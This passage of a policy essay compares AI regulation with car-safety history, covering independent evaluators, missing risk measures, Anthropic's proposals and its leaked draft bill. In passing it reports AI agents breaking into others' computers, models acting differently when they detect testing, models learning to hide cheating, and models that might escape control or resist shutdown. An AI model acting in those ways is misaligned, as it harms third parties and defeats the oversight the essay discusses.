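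Lawsuits could fill part of the gap, as they did with GM's ignition switch. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue a chatbot company over her son's suicide and treated the app as a product for some of her claims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. Neither the ruling nor the directive settles who should pay when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer.

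### Testers who need permission

IIHS can buy a car from a dealer, crash it and publish the result without the carmaker's permission. Outsiders can pay to use a released AI model and test it in much the same way. But the models behind the worst incidents of 2026 were running inside the companies that built them, where outsiders need the company's permission to test them.

In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get access like an employee's and would publish their risk assessments. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. It thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can remove confidential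 information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

METR soon ran into the limits of this arrangement. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR disclosed the redactions and described the missing evidence as far as it could. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement in a way that nobody has to trust IIHS, because anyone with enough money can buy the same car and repeat the crash test.

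### The missing crash test

A crash test produces numbers that engineers know how to interpret, such as the head injury criterion. The legal limit for that criterion derives from experiments in which researchers dropped cadaver heads onto hard surfaces to find out how much acceleration fractures a skull.

AI tests also produce numbers, but nobody has measured how those numbers relate to harm in the same way. A higher score on a hacking test is a reason to worry more, because the score shows roughly what the model can do. But the damage also depends on who uses the model, what they want and what protections surround it. OpenAI's usual protections, for example, made one of its models far less likely to break into other systems. A test of the model alone can therefore greatly overstate or understate the risk.

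Measuring bad behaviour directly can miss rare failures. If a model never misbehaves in 10,000 test runs that resemble ordinary use, a tester can be 95 percent sure that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, that perfect test result would still be consistent with up to about 300 failures a day, and the tester wouldn't know how serious any of them might be.

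One crash test can stand in for many because cars of the same model crumple in nearly the same way. Tests of a language model are harder to generalise from, since it may behave well when someone asks for something one way and badly when they ask for it another way. A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a crash-test dummy can't do.

Because no such measure exists, lawmakers use things they can count instead. Under Anthropic's proposals of June 2026, the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to Quartz (2026). The EU's law uses the same threshold. This is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but a large amount of computing doesn't make a model dangerous, just as a car's horsepower doesn't determine whether its doors will stay shut.

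Even expert assessors with good access have to rely on judgement. METR reported that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a similar set of proposals from OpenAI and found that OpenAI had specified the override of state laws far more fully than how to measure risk or who would do the assessing. It concluded that most of what would make the system work doesn't exist yet.

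### What could a first standard require?

Haddon's agency could write its first car standards in a few months because most of the safety devices, test methods and pass marks already existed. AI companies have some safety devices, such as monitors and sandboxes, and evaluators have some test methods, but there are no agreed pass marks.

A regulator could still require precautions that some companies already take. OpenAI, for example, now monitors its agents during internal tests, and its automated monitors would have given early warning of the July break-in if they had been running. A rule requiring other companies to do the same would be easy to write. The state disclosure laws also codified existing practice, since the leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards.

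Rules like these specify what a company must do, whereas a car standard specifies the result it must achieve. A rule about method can force every company to keep using a bad one. The ignition interlock is the clearest example from cars. Even a rule about results led to air bags that were too forceful for children. Maheshri and Winston concluded that governments had made safety devices compulsory too early.

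AI regulators could easily make the same kind of mistake. In 2024, a rule requiring companies to train bad intentions out of a model's written reasoning would have sounded sensible, but OpenAI's experiment later showed that it would have taught models to hide their cheating.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's earlier caution about regulation in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that laws drafted in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, so that lawmakers could learn what the risks looked like and then write narrower rules. By June 2026 he thought they had learned enough to start writing those rules.

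### Approval before release

American carmakers don't need government approval to sell a new car, but makers of airliners and drugs do need it to sell new products. Amodei compared AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs" but took airliner regulation as his example. Under his June proposal, independent testers would check each advanced AI model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block the model or reverse its release.

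People who want AI models approved before release are asking for stricter rules than cars have. The case for such rules is that a carmaker can recall a faulty car, but a company can't recall a model that the public has downloaded, and a model that escapes its developer's control might resist being shut down.

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and it was much weaker than the proposals in Amodei's essay. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if the Commerce Department proved to a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The department would also have to prove that the danger involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and that it came from a biological weapon,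 a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

By comparison, NHTSA can order a recall itself, and the carmaker can then challenge the order. If a law like Anthropic's had covered cars, the Cobalt's ignition switch would have met the threshold of 50 deaths but probably not the requirement that the danger be imminent, because people died one at a time over many years.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of releasing the model. Evaluators could certify themselves, and companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering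 the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

Hashim also objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. This may be the draft's most serious fault if early rules are likely to be wrong. NHTSA could change its own air bag test in 1997, within months of learning how many children the bags had killed. Under Anthropic's draft, only Congress could have made such a correction, and the draft would have overridden the state laws that might have filled the gap. Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the wording on state laws. Hashim does think the draft handles company security and models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act.

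Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went much further on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants from legislation:

- A company would assess the risks whenever it began training an advanced model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test each model, and the government could block its release, its training or its internal use.
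- Outside evaluators would work inside every leading company.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- The law would limit how quickly AI advances across the whole industry.

Nothing in car regulation resembles the last two, and no regulator can stop GM from building a prototype. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, considerably longer than the 14 days Anthropic has already imposed on itself. He also thinks the comparison with cars may soon stop being accurate. In his June essay, he wrote that the most powerful systems might come to look less like airplanes or cars and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", which would call for stricter measures.

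### Who gains from the rules?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company was using regulation to shut out its competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning that a big company can spread the fixed costs of assessments and audits over a single family of models, but that the rules would be unworkable for the many small, specialised models other businesses are building.

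Anthropic's June proposals would spare startups the cost of assessments by applying only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research. A $10 million assessment would take about 2 percent of the AI revenue of a company just over the first threshold. But the exemption carries a risk, because people can download smaller models and strip out their safeguards.

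Sacks's suspicion is still reasonable, because Anthropic drafted a bill that would have made its own models harder to block. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. The history of cars suggests judging a rule by its effects, whatever its backers' motives. Carmakers lobbied for seat belt laws only because they wanted to avoid installing air bags, and the laws worked anyway. But the carmakers' own committee had advised against belts in 1955.

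### Sixty-seven years

Henry Bliss died in 1899, and Johnson signed the car safety law 67 years later, in 1966. AI regulation has moved much faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the EU's AI law came into force in August 2024, and the Commission could enforce its rules on advanced models from August 2026. Congress acted on cars after about 1.5 million deaths, while European lawmakers acted on AI before it had done comparable harm, so they had far less evidence about what to require.

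Measuring delay in years makes AI regulation look more timely than it is, because AI changes faster than car crashes did. Even a very late car safety rule addressed the right hazard, since crashes hadn't changed. Amodei notes that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. VandeHei and Allen found that eleven weeks after he first called for a slowdown, in September 2026, the United States had no new laws and no real enforcement.

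Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised an AI bill. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate.

Even a willing government would need time to regulate AI. Haddon's agency had its first car safety standards in force 16 months after Johnson signed the law, and it could copy most of them from existing standards. If Congress passed an AI law early in 2027 and the regulator moved as quickly, the first standards would take effect in mid-2028. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI would probably amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if progress continued at the same pace for only another year or two.
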